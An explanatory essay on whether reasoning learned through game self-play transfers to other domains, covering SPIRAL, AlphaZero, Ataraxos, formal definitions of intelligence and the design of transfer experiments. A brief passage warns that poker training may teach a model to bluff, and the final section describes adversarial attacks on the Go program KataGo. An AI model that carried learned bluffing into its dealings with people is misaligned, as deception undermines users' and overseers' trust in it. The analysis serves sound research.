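# Does strategic reasoning learned in simulated conflicts transfer to other domains, and would that show general intelligence?

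## The question and the terms it needs

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) further trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, only by having it play three simple competitive games against itself: tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a trading game. Afterwards, the model's score on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, rose from 73.4 to 78.2 per cent, and its score on AMC-23, a set of problems from an American school contest, rose from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent.

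Results like this raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the skill transferred, meaning that something the model learned in play made it better at mathematics. The second is whether such transfer shows general intelligence. Even a real gain may come only from the model learning to format its answers the way the marking program accepts, or the games may have drawn out mathematics that it had already absorbed from text, which researchers call elicitation. People are also poor judges of such cases. Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and machine learning, that when a machine does something that would take a very clever person, we assume it will do well elsewhere too, because a person would.

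### Games, opponents and hidden cards

In research, a game is a formal object with players, a set of states (every possible arrangement of the board, or of the cards and bets), and a list of actions open to each player in each state. It also has a transition rule, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance, and a reward function, which gives each player a number. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) also includes observations, the part of the state each player can see. A player's policy is a rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and the player aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole game.

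A simulated conflict is a game or simulation in which the agents' aims are at least partly opposed. Examples include tic-tac-toe, poker and war games. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, so if the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1. Many conflicts are not zero-sum. For example, two traders who value wheat and wood differently can both gain from a trade, though each would still prefer better terms.

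Games also differ in what the players know. In chess and Go, both sides see the entire board. Poker and the video game StarCraft have hidden information, meaning facts about the state of the game that one player knows and another does not. In StarCraft, for example, each side sees only part of the map.

Kuhn poker, the three-card game in the experiment above, is small enough to show how hidden information affects a decision. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the remaining card stays face down. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then either call (match the bet, after which the higher card wins) or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. A player with the Jack should always fold to a bet, because the Jack cannot win and calling loses two chips instead of one. The decision is harder with the Queen, because the right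 reply depends on the probability *q* that the player who bet holds the Jack. Calling yields 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2 chips on average and folding yields −1, so calling is better when *q* is above one quarter.

But *q* also depends on how often the opponent bluffs. If the opponent always bets with a King and bets with a Jack with probability *b*, then *q* = *b*/(1 + *b*), and calling is profitable once *b* exceeds one third. An opponent who has done the same calculation will choose *b* with that in mind. This is a simple case of strategic reasoning, which means choosing actions while taking into account what other agents know, want and will do in response.

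### Learning from rewards, and from oneself

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and is changed so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In one common family of methods, the system plays a game to the end and the training program compares the result with a predicted result. If the result is better than predicted, the program adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the actions the system took slightly more probable. If it is worse, the program makes those actions less probable. Larger differences lead to larger adjustments. Nobody marks individual moves as good or bad, so a blunder in a won game also becomes slightly more probable. Useful moves become more probable than blunders only over many games.

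Training reinforces whatever wins, including rules of thumb that work in only one game and so don't transfer to other domains. *Stratagem* (2026) lists this dependence on a single domain among the barriers that keep game training from improving reasoning more widely.

The training also needs opponents, and games are most informative when either side could win. A beginner who meets only champions loses whatever it does, so its rewards carry almost no information about which moves were better. A champion who meets only beginners has much the same problem, because it almost always wins. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a scheme that picks each opponent with a weight of *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the learner's chance of beating that opponent. This weight is largest when *x* is one half.

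Self-play gets close to that point without any calculation. It is reinforcement learning in which a system plays against copies of itself, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts past versions as well. A copy is exactly as strong as the original, so the difficulty starts about right and stays that way as the system improves. Bansal and colleagues add that the opponent supplies most of the complexity. Go has very simple rules, but a good opponent makes it hard. In an early example recounted by Plaat, Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon, started from random moves, reached the level of an intermediate human player by playing itself, and became world class once Tesauro added a simple search.

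Liu and colleagues measured how evenly matched their models were with their opponents. Throughout training, one model won between 50 and 53 per cent of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. A second model, trained against one fixed opponent, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, by which point it had less to learn from that opponent.

Opponents of equal strength are not necessarily varied, however. A system can learn to beat its current self while forgetting how to beat an earlier version, and so go round in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always counters the last move. *MAESTRO* (2023) raises this problem. Bansal and colleagues met a related one with simulated bodies that raced and wrestled. When each agent trained only against the newest version of its rival, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly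 chosen older versions was steadier. But *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in that card game, training against the current self led to better play than training against older copies, so the best mix of opponents probably depends on the game.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text and not yet tuned to follow instructions or reason at length. Developers then usually tune it on examples written by experts and on people's preferences between answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) credit this approach with making language models so general. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. On a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer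 matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

Games suit this arrangement because the program that runs the game can also determine who won, so nobody has to write problems or solutions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and training raised or lowered the probability of the reasoning as well as the move. Skills could plausibly transfer from poker to algebra this way, since a model that has learned to list the possible cases before it bets may also list them before it solves an equation. A Go program trained from scratch cannot transfer skills this way, because it takes only a board position as input and cannot be given a geometry problem.

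### How far a skill travels

Transfer is a change in performance on one task, for better or worse, caused by training on another. The main difficulty is showing what caused the change, because a model's score can change after training for reasons unrelated to the training's subject matter. To look for transfer, researchers need a held-out task, which they exclude from training and use as a test.

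Psychologists divide transfer by distance. Near transfer reaches tasks that closely resemble the training task, and far transfer reaches tasks that share little with it on the surface. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra, where a benefit to geometry would be near transfer and a benefit to Chinese would be far transfer. They acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous and mention finer scales, with steps such as "nearest" and "less near". *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* distinguishes the two by whether a strategy can be reused. A strategy learned in training may also work on a near-transfer test, but a far-transfer task offers no obvious strategy to reuse.

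For game-trained systems, a scale with several levels is more useful than a single dividing line. One example of such a system is a language model trained to play Kuhn poker and no other game.

| Test | What may carry over | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker against an unfamiliar opponent | Rules, cards and odds | How often this opponent bluffs |
| Kuhn poker with five cards instead of three | Betting and bluffing | The odds for every hand |
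| Pig Dice, in which a player keeps rolling for points and loses the turn's points on a 1 | Weighing a risk against a gain | The rules and the moves, with no hidden cards |
| A negotiation over wheat, wood and brick | An opponent with private information | Offers in ordinary language, and deals that help both sides |
| A geometry problem | Perhaps the habit of working through cases | Nearly everything, including the absence of an opponent |

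Even a small change to the training game can separate systems that look similar on the original. Liu and colleagues compared their self-play model with one that had learned by copying 25,000 winning games of a larger model. At three-card poker, the training game, the self-play model won 53.9 per cent of its games and the copying model won 43.6 per cent. With five cards, the self-play model still won 50.1 per cent, while the copying model fell to 28.6 per cent. Much of what the copying model had learned seems to have been tied to the three particular cards.

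The upper rungs are harder to put in order, because tasks can differ in several ways at once. *A Special Issue Introduction* summarises a scheme by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci that separates the knowledge domain from the physical, social and functional setting, the lapse of time and the modality (speech or writing, for instance). On such a scheme, negotiation is close to poker in that both involve reading an opponent, but far from it in subject matter. Geometry is further still, and it involves no opponent. If poker practice improves geometry, the skill or habit that transferred cannot be strategic reasoning as such. It must be something learned alongside it, such as patience with long arguments or merely a tidier way of writing down the answer.

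A second complication is specific to language models. Geometry is very different from poker, but a base model has normally already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Although Liu and colleagues kept mathematics out of the game training, they could not remove it from the model's earlier training. A test can therefore be held out from the games without being new to the model. A gain on such a test is weaker evidence that the model learned something than the same gain on a task unlike anything in its training text.

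### Why simulated conflicts attract both sides

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that breeds fast enough for geneticists to run many experiments. Plaat, who tells the story, says games suit research because their rules specify exactly what is allowed, they have a definite end, and wins and losses measure progress beyond dispute. Training on games also takes fairly few resources. A training run like the one that opened this section took eight specialised processors about 25 hours, which is beyond some university groups but modest for the industry, and it required no hand-written problems. A competitive game also forces a system to plan against an opponent who is trying to spoil the plan.

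People who expect such training to produce broad ability find all this encouraging. Physics World reported that David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, told an audience in Heidelberg that giving machines the knowledge humans already have leaves open the deepest question, which is how AI "can learn for itself to solve problems". Self-play is the clearest example so far of a machine doing that.

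Sceptics argue that the same properties make a game a closed world. The rules never change in the middle of a game, the list of actions is complete, and there is one agreed measure of success. Plaat contrasts this with preparing a meal, performing a dance and falling in love, where the goals and rules are mostly unstated. Silver and Sutton, as quoted in notes on *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), concede that earlier agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. Liu and colleagues say it remains open whether their method would work in more complex and open-ended environments, and add that the habits a model appears to discover may come from the design of the game.

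The answer matters for forecasting. If practice at narrow tasks reliably produces wider ability, a list of the tasks developers train for will understate what their systems can soon do. If it does not, each new ability needs its own training, and a record score at a game is little evidence of ability at anything else. The answer also matters for safety, because a developer who trains a system for a narrow purpose may give it wider abilities than intended and may not think to test for them. Poker, for example, rewards bluffing as well as calculation, and testing the system on mathematics problems would not show whether the bluffing had transferred too.

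## What would count as evidence of general reasoning

A researcher who calls a game-playing system "general" may mean one of three things. A general algorithm is a training method that produces good players of many games, with a separate training run for each game. A general agent is a single trained system that performs many tasks without further training. A fast learner becomes competent at an unfamiliar task after little practice.

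DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clear case of a general algorithm, since one self-play method produced very strong programs for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But each program had its own network, and the chess network cannot choose a move in Go. Each also needed millions of practice games, which is slow learning by human standards. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates the learning system from the game-specific program it produces, and treats only the learning system as a candidate for intelligence.

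A general agent does not have to learn quickly. A programmer could join a hundred specialist programs with a switch that sends each task to the right one, and the combined program would perform those hundred tasks but fail at the next. A fast learner may also start out able to do very little. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid but adapts quickly, and they conclude that solving a hard problem immediately depends more on experience than on intelligence.

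If the same training method works for poker, tic-tac-toe and a trading game, that is evidence about the generality of the algorithm. A higher mathematics score after training on poker is evidence about the generality of the trained model. Neither result shows how quickly the model would learn an unfamiliar game, which researchers would have to test by counting how many times it must play one to learn it.

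### Reward across every computable environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened. An environment μ receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Chess against a particular opponent is one environment, and guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads is another. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

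The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of program needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has an eighth of that. Some unequal weighting is necessary because E is infinite, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in most of the heavily weighted environments.

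An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, not on how hard it is to do well there, so a game with short rules can outweigh an environment with long rules in which every action earns the same reward.

Systems that excel at only one task score badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a high reward in chess but little in any other environment, and chess carries only a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that records which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas engineers would have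 to modify Deep Blue.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because K is not computable in general. Proving that a program is the shortest with a given output requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that will. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimate Υ by running agents on a random sample of programs. Changing the programming language can also change K, by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small, but even 10 bits would change a weight about a thousandfold.

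*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection seems right for transfer, because someone who wants to know whether poker training helps with negotiation has no particular reason to weight tasks by program length. The sum in the definition is more useful. If game training changes an agent, its universal intelligence changes by the weighted sum of all its gains and losses. A model that improves at algebra but gets worse at following instructions might have become less general, so a transfer test should include tasks on which the model could get worse.

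### Skill relative to what went in

The universal measure gives full credit for reward however the agent came to be good at earning it. An agent whose designers had built in the solution to every common environment would score very well. Chollet objects to exactly this kind of credit. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly:

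intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the system's score on a task. Priors are the part of a solution the system had before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution the training examples leave out. If the simplest program that does well in training also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for solving it. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of programs, so his formula is no easier to compute exactly than Υ.

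Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to win 60 per cent of their games at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. A test of skill would score them equally, but by this definition the system that needed 50 games is far more intelligent. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests based on Chollet's ideas, argues that developers can use unlimited training data or built-in knowledge to raise a system's skill, which hides how well the system generalises. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

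Chollet uses OpenAI Five as an example of skill that comes from training rather than general intelligence. The program beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after an enormous amount of self-play. It played a restricted version of the game with a small share of the characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions soon found strategies that reliably beat it.

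Language models are hard to judge by this definition because their prior knowledge comes from a vast body of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, so the denominator is large and mostly unknown. A large gain in mathematics from twenty-five hours of tic-tac-toe, poker and trading looks efficient if that practice is all we count. Any mathematics the model had already learned from text also counts, as part of its priors, and makes the gain less efficient.

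*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but it grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough for a transfer experiment. If game practice makes a model learn other things faster, that is a sign of more general ability.

### A common factor behind test scores

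Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single ability, which he called *g*, explains the pattern.

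A statistician can look for a common factor by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, that sum captures (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. The share is 20 per cent for five uncorrelated tests and 60 per cent for five tests that correlate at 0.5. In human samples, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

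Language models show a stronger pattern. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that accounted for 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

The number of factors is less settled. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variation in its data, but up to three factors were larger than random data would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study of 29 models that found separate factors for language modelling and reasoning.

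Ilić and Gignac used no spatial tests, and they acknowledge that similarities among the tests they did use may have inflated the general factor they found. They called this factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models learned in training.

Time also inflates the correlations between benchmark scores. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both grow with age. Similarly, newer language models are better than older ones at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, one component explained 90 per cent of the variation. After he removed the trend over time, it explained 77 per cent. The sample is small, but much of the shared variation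 seems to remain.

What remains may still not be a general ability. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain history, computer code and arithmetic. A model that has learned more of that text will do better at all three, so the scores will correlate even if the model handles each subject separately. Krakauer names this as a rival explanation, and adds that laboratories optimise their models for well-known benchmarks. He distinguishes a statistical factor, which summarises correlations, from a causal factor, which is a real capacity that produces them. Psychologists have argued about the same distinction in people for a century. In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor appears whenever tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, even without a general ability behind them.

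Krakauer's evidence for a trade-off between kinds of skill is weaker than it appears. When he removes the common factor, the ten correlations between benchmarks average −0.24, and seven of them become negative. But his five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, so the negative average is almost entirely a product of the arithmetic. The particular pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science, may be more informative.

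A common factor such as *g* is inferred from correlations between test scores across a population of test-takers. A single model before and after training provides no such correlations, so a transfer experiment cannot show that the model has acquired *g*. It can show whether the scores changed as they would if a common factor had risen, with gains on many tests and larger gains on the tests most closely tied to the factor. A gain in mathematics alone would be evidence against such a rise. But better formatting can produce the same pattern as a rise in a common factor, because a model that starts putting its answers where the marking program reads them will score higher on every test the program marks.

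### Building a transfer test

A team testing whether poker training improves a language model's logical reasoning should choose its tests before training starts. Suppose the training has no effect, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a "significant" gain by luck. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so a team that runs all 20 and reports the best result will more often than not report a gain that came from luck. Similarly, if the team saves a copy of the model every hour and keeps the one with the highest logic score, it has used the logic test as part of the training.

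The team also needs a fair baseline, which is the model's score before game training. If that score is too low, the training will look more effective than it was. The team should give the original model the same instructions, the same space to write out its reasoning and the same marking program as the trained model. It should also show the original model a few correctly formatted answers, because a base model may solve a problem and then keep writing, so that the program marks the wrong number.

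The comparison models then need the same training budget. Teams can match the number of training updates, the amount of text the model writes, or the computing time, but they often cannot match all three. The choice matters because a poker model that writes 2,000 words before every bet gets ten times as much practice in long reasoning as a comparison model that writes 200 words per problem, even if both get the same number of updates.

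With the budget fixed, the team can add controls, each meant to isolate one cause. One control rewards the model only for giving answers in the right format, whether or not they are correct. Another trains it on problems that involve no game and no opponent. A more demanding control keeps poker but replaces the adaptive opponent with a fixed one, which would show whether responding to another player's strategy made a difference.

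The transfer effect is then a subtraction:

transfer effect = score of the trained model − score of the control model

The answer depends on the control. The numbers below are invented, and stand for percentages of logic problems solved.

| Model (invented scores) | Score | Game-trained score minus this score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 40 | 12 |
| Trained only to format its answers | 45 | 7 |
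| Trained on non-game problems, equal budget | 51 | 1 |
| Trained on games | 52 | |

Compared with the original model, game training is worth 12 points, and a press release could truthfully say so. But formatting alone accounts for 5 of them. Practice on problems without a game brings the score up by another 6, and 1 point is left that only the games explain. (Splitting the gain this way assumes that the separate effects add up, which they may not.)

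The 7 points above the format control may also have transferred, as a real improvement in reasoning that games and other problems produce equally well. How impressive that is depends on the non-game problems. If they were logic problems much like the test, poker did as well as direct practice, which would be a striking case of far transfer. If they were, say, spelling puzzles, nearly any exercise would have produced the same gain, and we learn little about poker. In either case, only 1 point is evidence that *strategic* reasoning transferred, because the non-game problems had no opponents or hidden cards.

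A 1-point difference is also very hard to distinguish from chance. On a test of 400 questions, a score of about 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 points from the choice of questions alone. If the team treated the two scores as independent, it would need about 20,000 questions before a 1-point difference was twice its standard error. It would need fewer if it compared the models question by question, because both tend to get many of the same questions right.

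More test questions don't reduce the variation caused by luck in training, however. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as which cards the program deals. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end up several points apart. If the standard deviation across such runs were 3 points, the difference between the averages of five runs of each kind would still have a standard error of about 1.9 points. One run of each kind would provide almost no evidence about a small effect.

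The last check is whether the model has already seen the test questions with their answers. Subtracting the original model's score does not remove this problem. If the original model has memorised some answers but seldom produces them, game training may make it produce them more often, and the increase will look like better reasoning. The team can search the training text for the questions, if it has access, or use questions written after the model's training data ends. It can also change the names and numbers in old questions and check whether the gain remains. Chollet would also keep the test tasks unknown to the developers, since developers who know the tasks can build in the solutions.

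### What to look for in a result

No single experiment is likely to satisfy all three definitions of general intelligence, but they point to much the same features of a convincing result:

- The gain should appear on several different targets, with the losses reported too. A gain in mathematics, negotiation and an unfamiliar game would say more than a gain on three mathematics tests, which may all measure nearly the same thing.

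- Some of the targets should be far from the training game. Chollet distinguishes local generalisation, to new cases of a familiar task, from broad generalisation, to a wide family of related tasks, and extreme generalisation, to tasks that share only abstract features with anything seen before. Beating an unfamiliar poker player is local. A new kind of game is nearer to broad.

- The gain should remain after the team subtracts the best control and allows for luck, both in the questions and in the seeds. A small gain over a strong control is better evidence than a large gain over the original model.

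- The effect should appear in models from different developers and of different sizes. If it appears in only one family of models, something in that family's earlier training may be responsible, and the games may only have drawn it out.

- The trained model should learn something new faster than the control does. A team could give both models an unfamiliar game and count how many rounds each needs to reach the same standard, say 200 for the game-trained model against 500 for the control. It should follow them for long enough, because early scores can mislead. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent earns 0.9 points a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 points and earns 1 point a round from then on. After 100 rounds the explorer is behind by 90 points to 36, and after 1,000 it is ahead by 936 to 900.

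## Agents trained from scratch in games and simulated worlds

An agent trained from scratch begins as a neural network with random weights. It has not been trained on text, so any mathematical ability it shows after playing a game cannot come from earlier reading, and its designers can list almost everything it started with. These agents are therefore a cleaner test of transfer than language models, although they can attempt far fewer tasks. Most of the well-known experiments date from before 2025, with one major exception, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

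### One method, separate players

AlphaZero, the 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, is general only in that the same algorithm can learn different games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game. Its network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. This search favors moves that the network rates highly and that have led to good positions so far, but it also explores moves it has rarely visited. It produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's because it comes from looking ahead.

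When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.8 and the program lost, the term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, whereas a forecast of −0.5 would have made it only 0.25. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the third keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. The network gradually learns to guess the search's results without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

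The formula doesn't refer to any particular game. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They also removed a shortcut that the earlier AlphaGo Zero had used. A Go position is equivalent to its mirror image, so one game can supply several training examples. This doesn't work in chess because pawns move only forward. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Plaat finds it surprising that a single architecture could play all three games, and credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

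The experiment could not have detected transfer between the games, because each of its three separate training runs started from random numbers. A team could test for transfer by starting the shogi training from the finished chess network and counting how many fewer practice games it needed than a network trained from scratch. A reduction seems plausible, since both games have a king to protect and pieces with fixed ways of moving.

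### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces

The recent exception is Ataraxos, a Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues presented in a November 2025 preprint, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the journal version to the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and at least one leaves the board. The hidden pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, so a Stratego program cannot list everything its opponent might hold, as a poker program can.

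Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them, and the two learned together through self-play. When information is hidden, self-play is especially likely to cycle through the same strategies. If Red bluffs often, Blue learns to attack every threatening piece. Red then stops bluffing, Blue becomes cautious, and bluffing works again. Ataraxos reduces this cycling with a penalty that pushes its choices towards randomness and with limits on how far each update can change them. The penalty is strong and the updates are large while the program is weak, and both shrink as it improves. When the team reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first but its play lost variety. It then learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

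After self-play ended, the team trained a third network to predict the identities of hidden pieces. Its training data came from games between the finished players, where its predictions could be checked against the true identities. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so if it has placed the opponent's only Marshal on one square, it won't place another elsewhere.

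Before each move, Ataraxos uses these guesses to look ahead. With 20 legal moves, it samples about 50 arrangements of the enemy pieces, tries every move against each arrangement and plays on for 40 moves in all, which makes 1,000 short simulations. Its move network plays both sides. The program averages the forecasts at the end of the simulations to get a value *q* for each move, and then chooses a move *m* with probability proportional to:

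[e^*q*(*m*) × ρ(*m*)^α × π₀(*m*)^β]^(1/(α + β))

Here π₀ is the move network's original probability and ρ is the probability under nearly random play. The team set α to 0.002 and β to 0.02. If two moves are otherwise equal but one has a value 0.05 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, the better move becomes about ten times as likely (e^(0.05/0.022)). The program still picks its move at random according to these probabilities, which helps conceal its pieces.

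The team also measured how much each part contributed, using Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. The move network alone rated 2,095, and adding search raised this to 2,218. When the team replaced the learned guesses about hidden pieces with guesses that assumed random play, the rating was 2,148, although its margin of error slightly overlaps that of the 2,218 figure. Removing π₀ from the formula cut the rating to 1,733, well below that of the network without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that, without π₀, the search began to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

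Ataraxos takes account of what another player knows and will do, but it models that player as itself. Against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it guessed his hidden pieces as if he arranged and moved them the way it does, and it did not change its strategy during the match. It still won in July 2025, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws, even though Niemeijer knew it would not adapt and the games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare. At the world championship the following month, it won 38 of 40 games against people attending.

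DeepMind's program DeepNash held the earlier record. DeepMind (2022) reported that it had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, which the company called the largest online Stratego platform. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had left Gravon by then and that the opponents were far below the top human level. DeepNash later won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship. It had needed about 5.5 billion practice games, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos.

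That is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency for a Stratego program, but it is still slow learning by human standards. Someone who played ten games every day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, so Ataraxos needed roughly 900 such lifetimes of play. Ataraxos looks much less impressive by a measure of intelligence that divides skill by experience, as Chollet's does, than by its match result.

RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* called Ataraxos extremely versatile and reported that, after small modifications, it also did well at three games besides standard Stratego: Barrage Stratego, which uses fewer pieces; Hanabi, a cooperative card game; and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In a new 50-game Barrage series against Niemeijer, the program won 31 games, lost 14 and drew 5, and in two-player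 Hanabi it averaged 24.65 points out of 25.

But besides making "small modifications", the team trained new networks for every game, which took 12 days on four processors for Barrage and two days for dou dizhu. The Hanabi and dou dizhu networks also had different designs from the Stratego ones. The team never had the Stratego player try Hanabi, so the results show that the method works for several games with hidden information, much as AlphaZero's results did for three games without it. Even within Stratego, the team didn't try to have one network both arrange the pieces and move them, because it considered these unrelated tasks.

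### How KataGo loses to players it should beat

Strong play can also be narrow within a single game. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. During their searches they could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but they had no access to its weights.

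The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used in computer Go, a few scattered enemy stones are enough to cancel the points for territory that KataGo had treated as its own. The team then prohibited KataGo from passing until it was safe and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Both adversaries played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat them.

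More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the ring attack, but the attack still won most games. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, when KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the attack won 95.7 per cent of games. At ten million visits, it won 72 per cent. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and the adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs it had never trained against.

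KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions with such rings, and the updated program defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others against adversaries that had to find new attacks on each improved program.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
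|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no passing defence | Early pass | None | 99.9% |
| 2022, with passing defence | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, no passing defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained further | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
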